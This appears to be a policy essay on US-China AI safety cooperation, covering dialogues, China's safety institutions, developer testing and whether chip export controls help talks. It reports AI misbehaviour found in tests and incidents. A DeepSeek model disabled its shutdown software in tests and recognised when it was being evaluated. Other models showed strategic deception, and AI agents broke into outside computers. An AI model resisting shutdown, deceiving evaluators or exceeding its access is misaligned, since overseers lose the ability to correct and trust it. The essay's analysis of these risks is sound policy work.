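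The study documents the essays' readership, but its claim that they affect policy is an inference from Matt Sheehan's work on how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into the drafting of regulations. The study also weakens the case for paying specialists to spread these ideas, because Chinese editors found and translated the essays on their own. It may be more useful for specialists to explain what the editors cut. A Chinese engineer who knows Amodei's fears only from an edited version may not know why he wants to deny China chips.

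### Track-two dialogues

In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior scientists from China and the West meet to discuss extreme risks and publish joint statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, proposes requiring developers to show their own governments that a system will not cross such lines.

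Some of this language reappeared in a document that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) shared at its launch in Paris in February 2025. The document called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warnings about AI that could threaten human existence. Singer and colleagues name Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who signed two of the IDAIS statements, among the people who helped build the association. Given the overlap in wording and people, the idea probably came from the dialogues, though the association might have borrowed it from elsewhere.

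The statements are not binding, and developers in both countries kept building more capable systems. The Shanghai participants saw behaviour in existing systems that comes close to crossing a limit the scientists had set the year before.

Analysts disagree about how much influence the Chinese participants have at home. Singer and colleagues write that academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, and that Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical. It says that academics are debating intensely while the government has become much more cautious about making rules, and concludes that many of the discussions seem to have had limited influence. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, suggests that American officials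 look for counterparts in the state planning commission and the foreign ministry. Track-two dialogues mostly involve professors instead.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it plausible that some Chinese experts speak about safety to place themselves among the world's far-sighted scientists. But it rejects the idea that their statements are propaganda for foreigners, because most of those it examines are in Chinese and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences. Research output is a better test of sincerity than speeches. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models, yet his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, began speaking publicly about safety more recently, but his laboratory does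 much of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities.

### How China got its own safety institute

CnAISDA is the best-documented case of foreign contact affecting a Chinese institution. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Britain invited China to its November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, despite considerable controversy. There the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. Some well-connected Chinese experts then wanted a Chinese counterpart.

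At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the American-based scientist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. In July the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete to become the national institute. In September Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a Chinese network for AI development and safety. The association that launched in Paris five months later was a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua, so the government did not have to choose between them.

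The interviews and dates support most of this account. The claim that the British and American institutes prompted the Chinese association is an inference, but a strong one, because Fu Ying publicly presented the association as China's equivalent of them. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, so the foreign contact that produced the association may also explain why its work focused on international engagement.

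At the time of their June 2025 study, the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association did not test models, although several of its members did. Its website seemed to exist only in English. The word "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

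The association gained some standing in China in July 2025, when it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. At the 2026 conference, Beijing's main diplomatic initiative was a new World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes the organization's aim as closing the "intelligence gap" for developing countries.

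Foreign ideas have spread further in China when a Chinese body restated them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger precautions. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign then, and two more followed in Paris. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry later issued its own version, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues count the domestic version as a victory for the people who had brought the idea to China.

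### Concordia AI's work

Concordia AI has done more technical work than most groups engaged in dialogue. It worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory to write a framework for managing risks from advanced models. The laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas of risk in July 2025. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would engage in strategic deception, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026).

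Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, now chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety. The vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the public security ministry. At the first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group is one of the most direct ways for cooperative work to influence a Chinese standard. The framework, the tests and the appointment are on record, but it is still a guess that the group will adopt the framework's methods. The laboratory might also have run its tests without Concordia AI, because Zhou says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016.

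Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng also helped write the first International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her too. After Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, Chinese authors cited the report to argue that the world needed to manage AI's risks and that only the two countries could lead it to an effective framework, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Their argument for cooperation openly relied on a text that cooperation-minded specialists had helped write. However, much of the evidence for Concordia AI's influence comes from Concordia AI, and these authors may have wanted a dialogue anyway.

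Since 2025 Concordia AI has also published regular measurements of cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers in China and abroad. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the monitoring platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Chinese regulators can now read such findings in a domestic source, without relying on an American agency.

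### From warnings to rules

China's AI governance framework is the clearest sign that officials have adopted the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. TC260, the committee that writes technical standards for cybersecurity, released version 2.0 with another state body on 15 September 2025. The framework also warns that open-source models make it easier for misuse to spread, a notable admission because most leading Chinese developers release their models openly. It is not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

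Version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and describes models that obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and conceal what they can do. Safety researchers in both countries have been studying these subjects, so the drafters may have learned of them through dialogues. They may equally have read about them in published papers, or reacted to the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers two months earlier, and the text alone doesn't show which.

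Neither version obliges developers to do anything, and according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a clause on AI added to China's Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new binding duties for them either. Chinese institutions also disagree about priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

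### What Chinese developers do

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published the newest broad review of developers' safety practice, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and for only nine at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

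The count measures what companies publish, and they may do more testing in private. It also treats each size and version of a model as a separate release and does not apply a main model's results to its variants, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). This lowers the percentage. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, whose record isn't perfect either. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed nine developers for its 2026 safety index, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply, but neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Even so, the absence of public tests for dangerous abilities is a serious gap, because the industry alliance's commitments predate June 2025.

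Direct tests have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In 2025 the US government found that standard tricks for getting past safety training drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 94 per cent of attempts, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* notes that the testers ran the downloaded models themselves, so the results don't reflect any filters DeepSeek adds to its online service. Anyone who wants to misuse an open model can also run it without those filters. In July 2026 British and American testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models in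 the comparison, so the test does not show how much better those safeguards are.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 tests on a version of DeepSeek V4.1 in October 2026, without money or special access from DeepSeek. The model performed better than earlier V4 models on several of them. When the testers warned it that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time. This fell to 2 per cent when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its ordinary behaviour may be worse, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

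To explain why independent testing matters in China, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told a state newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic work with outside evaluators (Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). Cooperation-minded specialists hope ideas will spread between the two countries in this way. Concordia AI's autumn briefings mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi. Nothing yet connects these changes to particular dialogues.

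### What rivals can safely share

The weak safeguards give American specialists a reason to offer technical help, despite the risk of leaks that RAND describes. Knight and Singer propose that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers but not reveal exactly what they find.

| Subject | Safe to discuss | To be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | How to set up the tests, and how to use other models as testers | The specific tactics that work |
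| Laboratory tests of biological or chemical help | Security rules and harmless substitutes for dangerous substances | Ways to draw out a model's help, and the knowledge that makes it dangerous |
| Safeguards | Content filters, limits on what an agent may do, usage restrictions | Methods that need access to a model's inner workings |

The laboratory tests show how the division would work. Researchers with different levels of experience try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous compound, some with a model's help and others with published literature alone. If those with the model do better, the model adds to the danger. An American expert could explain how to choose the stand-in and run the test safely without revealing the prompts that made the model useful.

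MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, endorse this agenda and want officials to treat it as an exchange of information. Each government would take the precautions it considered worthwhile, without bargaining over them, and tell the other what it had done, an approach Sheehan calls "parallel". The talks would exclude chip controls and pressure on China to restrict open models. This makes a meeting easier to arrange, but it leaves the two governments no way to deal with a developer whose own government sees no reason to act.

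The proposals have reached the policy debate, and official plans now resemble them. Knight and Singer published their article in early April 2026, and in May Bessent spoke of sharing "best practices" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. But on 7 April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and MacCarthy and Schonander call that announcement the turning point in reviving official talks. The governments would probably have resumed talks without the article. Specialists can more plausibly claim to have given officials an agenda at a time when officials needed one.

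Joint testing with a Chinese institution is also possible. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations. US trade restrictions on the academy make such work harder for American specialists.

### What China might have done anyway

Sceptics reply that China adopts safety measures when they suit it, and considerable evidence supports them. In 2015, eight years before the first IDAIS meeting, Huang Tiejun was already writing about machines that might surpass humans. Tsinghua's Zhang Bo warned in 2022 that people had lost control of quite simple AI systems. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, sees China's tighter rules and willingness to slow model releases as part of a decade-long plan to shape global AI governance and supply the developing world. Beijing also allowed the open release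 of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. *Will China crack down on open weight models*, in Tech Policy Press, attributes this to Beijing's own weighing of development against security.

The difference between China's binding and voluntary rules also supports the sceptics. The binding rules mainly cover political content, deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and the effects of AI on users, which the party cared about without foreign prompting. The measures with the clearest foreign origins, such as the companies' safety commitments and the talk of red lines, are voluntary. Engagement seems to have influenced what Chinese experts say and which institutions they build much more than it has influenced what the state requires of developers.

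Knight and Singer's example of gene editing is a more hopeful comparison. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, the government punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. At least on paper, many Chinese rules now match those in Europe and North America. The scandal was domestic, so China had its own reasons to act, but foreign standards gave its officials something to copy.

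If AI follows the same course, engagement is most valuable when it prepares rules before officials want them. Suppose Chinese regulators would require tests for dangerous abilities in 2030 without help, but contact with foreign experts brings this forward to 2028. The specialists would have gained two extra years of testing. If regulators would have acted in 2028 anyway, the gain might be only better tests, and if Beijing never wants such a rule, contact will not produce one.

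The sceptics' argument also supports cooperation, because rules that Beijing adopts for its own reasons are more likely to survive a quarrel with Washington than rules it adopts as a favour. A specialist who accepts this would spend less time persuading Chinese scientists that AI is dangerous, since many already believe it, and more time helping to design tests and incident reports that a Chinese regulator could require soon after an accident.

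## Have export controls helped or hindered talks with China?

Specialists can prepare tests and incident reports with Chinese colleagues, but only the two governments can agree on limits that bind developers in both countries. People who support chip controls as leverage expect them to make Beijing more willing to accept such limits, while critics expect them to reduce the trust that any agreement needs. American and Chinese officials discussed AI several times between May 2024 and November 2026, while Washington tightened and loosened its controls, so this record can be used to test both views.

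Governments can agree to meet, to state a principle, or to restrain their own developers. The leverage argument is about the last of these, and a meeting is only a step toward it. Trust matters at every stage, though a government can attend a meeting without it.

### The record by date

| Event | US controls at the time | Expected if controls give leverage | Expected if controls destroy trust | What happened |
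|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Tightened in October 2023 | China comes and offers something | China stays away, or comes only to protest | China came and protested, and no second round followed |
| Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Tightened again two weeks later | China offers more after the new rules | China backs out | The understanding stood, and China retaliated in trade |
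| Beijing summit, May 2026 | H200 sales licensed since January | China loses interest in a deal | China becomes more forthcoming | Agreement to start a dialogue, nothing signed |
| Limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models, June 2026 | A new kind of control, later partly reversed | China seeks a deal to regain access | Talks slip | Talks went ahead in September |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | H200 sales still licensed | Little reason for China to agree | Progress continues | A dialogue and an incident channel, no limits |
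| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Rule on rented compute took effect the same day | China offers a concession | China cancels or walks out | A spoken understanding on military AI, no limits on developers |

China did not accept a limit on its own developers at any of these dates, and it did not publicly call off a meeting on AI because of an export control. Beijing does cancel talks to punish Washington. In July 2024, for example, it suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not done the same over chips, which counts against the stronger form of the trust argument.

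At a summit in California in November 2023, four weeks after BIS tightened the chip limits, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks. The tighter limits therefore did not prevent talks on AI. But in Geneva the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, and the two governments did not meet again on AI before Biden left office. Both supporters and critics of using the controls as leverage can cite the Geneva talks as evidence.

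Neither country gave up much by agreeing in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that position for itself in 2022. BIS issued more chip rules 16 days after the meeting. China did not withdraw from the Lima statement in response, but the next day it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that manufacturers need for chips and weapons.

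In 2025 the same pattern worked in China's favor. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies that September. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, which American industry needs for magnets and electronics, and both governments shelved their measures under a trade truce. This is the clearest case in the record of a control bringing the other government to a settlement, but the settlement was about trade, and the United States gave up a control to get it.

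Washington became willing to license the H200 chip four months before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. At the meeting, the two leaders agreed to start a dialogue on AI, which fits the view that easing controls helps. But Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that they discussed guardrails and signed nothing. Beijing was also keeping most of the licensed chips out of the country, so gratitude for them probably didn't change its position on AI safety.

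### The order to Anthropic

The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models was unusual because it controlled the use of a finished model. The two presidents had agreed in May to hold talks, and officials held them in September. If controls on AI reliably damaged relations with China, such a broad new one might have delayed those talks.

The episode is a weak test, however, because people in China lost little access under the order, less than Canadians and Europeans did. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, and since September 2025 it had refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms.

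People who see export controls as leverage could find the Commerce Department's partial reversal of the order more interesting. A government can restore access to a model in a day, while lifting a chip ban takes months to have any effect, so model access would be easier to trade. Washington did not try to trade it, and China had no part in the order or the reversal.

### The September agreement

In September the trade negotiators, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, also led the first AI dialogue, in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. The presidents then approved the dialogue and incident channel, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists alongside tariff cuts, Iran, drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

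Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House and Beijing did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He expects that an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country would be an obvious trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

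Without such a threshold, the channel could fail in the case it is meant for. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an intrusion by a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack. A government that suspects the other of hostile intent has reason to doubt a phone call saying it was an accident. If chip controls add to that suspicion, they will make such a call harder to believe in a crisis, even if the two governments keep meeting as scheduled.

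Trump made clear that he was not offering to slow down. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, he told reporters that the United States led by at least a year, perhaps two, and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

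These remarks are a problem for the leverage argument, which requires a government that wants limits and will make concessions to get them. They also weaken any conclusion drawn from China's failure to offer limits, because Washington has not made a proposal that Beijing could reject.

### What Shenzhen produced

In the week of the November meeting, Trump put off some tougher chip limits, according to American media reports cited by CNA, and on 16 November he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". But the Commerce Department released its rule on rented compute that same day. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

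The rule took effect on 19 November, and Trump and Xi met that afternoon. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport the day before, which he had not done for any leader since taking office in 2013. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Bessent and secretary of state Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the meeting, and both of their departments had helped draft the new curbs. Bessent, who leads the AI talks, had complained publicly that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict Nvidia's sales. The Chinese government was therefore willing to discuss AI risk with one of the officials pressing hardest for controls, in the week when he got some of the controls he wanted.

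Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. Chinese officials and Trump both spoke of a planned improvement in relations, but only the American side gave details on AI, and only after the meeting.

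The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced on 20 November goes further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Bessent also did not explain how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve an entire operation or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation is enough, an army could then let software choose hundreds of targets.

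Also on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no date and didn't say what the guardrails would contain or how they would be negotiated. A day earlier he had told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails would be a private arrangement between the two governments, but that would leave out everyone else whose computers an AI agent might attack.

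Officials left the practical work, including the exchange on testing that Bessent expected, to the next round of the AI dialogue. They had scheduled that round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026).

Shenzhen is the clearest test on record because the control and the meeting fell on the same day and both concerned AI. China did not walk out, and it made no concessions to have the rule withdrawn. Someone who supports using controls as leverage can reply that the rule was three days old and that pressure takes longer to work. A critic of the controls can reply that China left chips out of its official account to be polite, and that its officials will now share less. Both replies are reasonable, and the public record does not contain enough evidence to confirm or reject either.

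### Trade, accidents and the two presidents

Trade explains much of the timing of the talks. The September dialogue was part of a round of trade consultations, and the presidents extended the trade truce during Xi's visit that week. The officials met when relations over tariffs were good, and AI was on the agenda partly because they were already meeting. In his opening remarks in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi he wanted China to do more for American farmers. If export controls did give him bargaining power that day, as some supporters of the controls argue, he was ready to use it to help soybean farmers.

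George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that easy agreements can build trust for harder ones. He may be right, but AI could then lose its place in the talks if the easy agreements fail.

The accidents of 2026 better explain why the two governments chose an incident channel in particular. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. In September, Bessent announced the plan for a channel and listed runaway agents and private groups with dangerous abilities as the risks he wanted to discuss, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. He blamed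 OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

When an American company lost control of its own product, Chinese officials had a reason to want a contact in Washington, whether or not they could buy Blackwell chips. Someone applying either the leverage argument or the trust argument to the state of chip controls would not have predicted a channel about rogue agents.

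The presidents also had their own reasons to talk. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress on 3 November, and an analyst quoted by CNA said he "desperately needed a win". Voters in both parties had turned against unlimited data centre construction, and KJZZ links Trump's new interest in guardrails to a series of technology outages in the United States. Xi benefits from talks that continue without requiring anything of him. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese scholar, Kuo Yu-jen, who thinks the Communist Party aimed "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

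Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that Beijing wants to stop a spiral of new controls and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. If she is right, the threat of further controls made Xi more accommodating in Shenzhen, which partly supports the leverage argument. That threat gives him a reason to be friendly to Trump, delay retaliation and perhaps buy more American goods, but it would give him a reason to accept a limit on AI only if Trump said that a limit would stop the spiral.

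Talks can also affect controls. Trump delayed some chip limits to avoid offending his host, and the 2025 truce suspended others. So when loose controls coincide with a good meeting, the meeting may have led to the loose controls. This weakens any claim that relaxing the rules improved relations in 2026. Six events are too few to show which caused which when so many other things were changing at once.

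### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials often object strongly to the controls, but they have not publicly made lifting them a condition for discussing AI risk. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who had attacked Amodei's essay earlier in September, called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Official handouts quoted Xi in Shenzhen as saying that differences the two countries cannot resolve for now "should be managed in a constructive way".

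Foreign minister Wang Yi came closer to linking export controls with AI cooperation on 13 November. Speaking to American visitors in Beijing, he asked for more cooperation in science, technology and AI, and also opposed politicising cooperation and stretching the idea of security too far, according to Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report. Chinese officials commonly use such language about export controls. For Wang, cooperation on AI seems to include access to technology, while the American officials in the dialogue want to talk about risk and keep the technology. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

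Chinese scholars of relations with the United States tend to treat the controls as a fixed condition. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's basic choice to compete. "We need not harbour excessive illusions in this regard", he told reporters. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who helps run the dialogue with Brookings, had already argued that practical cooperation should go on alongside the competition. Neither says the controls make cooperation impossible. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, puts more of the burden on Washington, which he says must take concrete steps to deal with the friction it has introduced.

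These are public statements, several in state media, and Chinese officials may set harder terms in private. Scholars who think that controls have already ruined the talks would also have little reason to say so to an American audience during a friendly summit. Still, if controls were the main obstacle to talks, Chinese officials would probably say so, since they have an incentive to get the controls lifted. Instead, they say that controls damage relations in general.

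Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, gave CNA a more specific reason for doubting that AI safety talks would make progress. She said that since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, Beijing has seen infighting in the American government, and Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favours selling chips to China, while Bessent wants to restrict them. A Chinese negotiator could work with either policy, but can't easily bargain with a government that might reverse itself after the next scandal. If Guo is right, the unpredictability of the controls hurts the talks more than their strictness does.

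### Would China accept second place?

Some people who want an international pause on AI argue that a wider American lead makes a deal harder, because neither China nor the United States would accept lower AI capabilities than the other. Chinese leaders remember how stronger powers exploited a technologically backward China in the century after the First Opium War, a history that China's constitution retells. They have also watched their country catch up in many industries since 1990, so they have no reason to think a lag in AI would be permanent.

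If this parity argument is right, only two outcomes are likely. Either the race goes on, perhaps with a few rules such as a ban on some autonomous weapons, or both countries accept the same limit on what AI may do. Since China is behind, an equal limit means the United States lets it catch up. Export controls make such an agreement harder because they antagonise Chinese leaders and, if they widen the American lead, American politicians would have to give up more to agree.

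This can be true even if the leverage argument is also true. Suppose, for example, that each month of lead benefits the United States by 1 unit and harms China by 1 unit, and that a deal benefits each country by 10 units because it makes a catastrophe less likely.

| Situation | United States gains | China gains |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 7 months, deal on equal limits | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
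| Lead of 14 months, deal on equal limits | 10 − 14 = −4 | 10 + 14 = 24 |
| Lead of 14 months, deal leaves a lead of 6 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 + 8 = 18 |

In this example, doubling the American lead makes China more willing to make a deal, as supporters of leverage say, but it also makes the United States refuse one. Both countries would be better off with a deal that leaves the United States somewhat ahead than with no deal. The disagreement is over whether Chinese leaders would sign it. They would gain 18 units, but they would still refuse if they found it intolerable to formally accept second place. American leverage is wasted unless Washington wants the deal enough to give up part of its lead.

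Trump's reasoning in September fits the middle row. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he said. Chan thinks that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. McGuire thinks the lead is too small to help. In his view, China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, and the modest results of the September summit may be near the most that the relationship can bear. His reasoning implies that a wider lead would help talks, while the parity argument implies that a narrower one would.

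The Cold War is the main historical evidence for the parity argument. Supporters suggest that nuclear treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up, and they are right about limits on arsenals. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing the numbers of strategic missiles and bombers. Moscow refused because a freeze would have preserved a large American advantage. The talks that led to the first limits opened in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. The two countries settled for rough parity in a 1972 agreement that let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers, while the United States stayed ahead in bombers and in the number of warheads its missiles could carry.

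But other agreements came much earlier. In 1963, when the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, the two governments set up a hotline between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both the year before. The situation in 2026 is more like 1963 than 1972, with a communication channel following an alarming incident while one country is far ahead.

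Parity may not have caused the 1972 agreement either. By then satellites allowed each country to count the other's missiles, the United States was paying for a war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China. The American missile defence programme also helped, because Soviet negotiators were eager to limit it. The Nixon administration justified the programme partly as something to bargain with. This supports the leverage argument, though the leverage depended on a president willing to trade the programme away.

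China has accepted a rule that left it behind the United States. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, when the United States had carried out more than a thousand. Neither country has ratified the treaty, but both have publicly declared a halt to nuclear explosions and kept to it. The treaty's rule is the same for all countries, however much each has learned from testing, so China could sign without accepting an inferior status. An AI rule could also apply equally to both countries. For instance, both governments might forbid developers to let AI systems build their own successors without human supervision. Under such a rule, the American lead would shrink slowly or not at all.

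In November 2026 Beijing again treated talking about risk differently from limiting arsenals. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen to discuss reducing nuclear risks. But the Global Times article that quoted Cui also argued that negotiations among the three were neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two. If Chinese leaders think the same way about AI, they will keep accepting incident channels and statements about human control while they are behind, but will resist any cap that would keep them behind.

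### From Miami to the end of the truce

Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian report. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a week after a Congress with Democratic majorities takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the Democrats to press for stricter chip controls. Some of the events that would help decide between the two arguments may therefore happen soon.

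The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, says Beijing would probably treat it as "a pretty big red line". That assessment is in tension with Toner's view that controls on machinery do little to antagonise China. If Congress passes the bill and China keeps the AI dialogue going, that will be the strongest evidence yet against the trust argument. If China instead drops the dialogue but keeps buying soybeans, critics will have the direct evidence they now lack.

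For the leverage argument to hold, the United States would have to offer to ease a specific control in return for a limit on AI that inspectors could check. Trump told Fox News during the Shenzhen trip that Washington might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but he did not ask for anything on AI safety in exchange.

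## How a China specialist might choose between the two kinds of work

A specialist with a job offer has to decide before another summit can show whether chip controls give Washington leverage. The most detailed public advice on the choice comes from 80,000 Hours, a career nonprofit that helped start the effective altruism movement.

### The 80,000 Hours review

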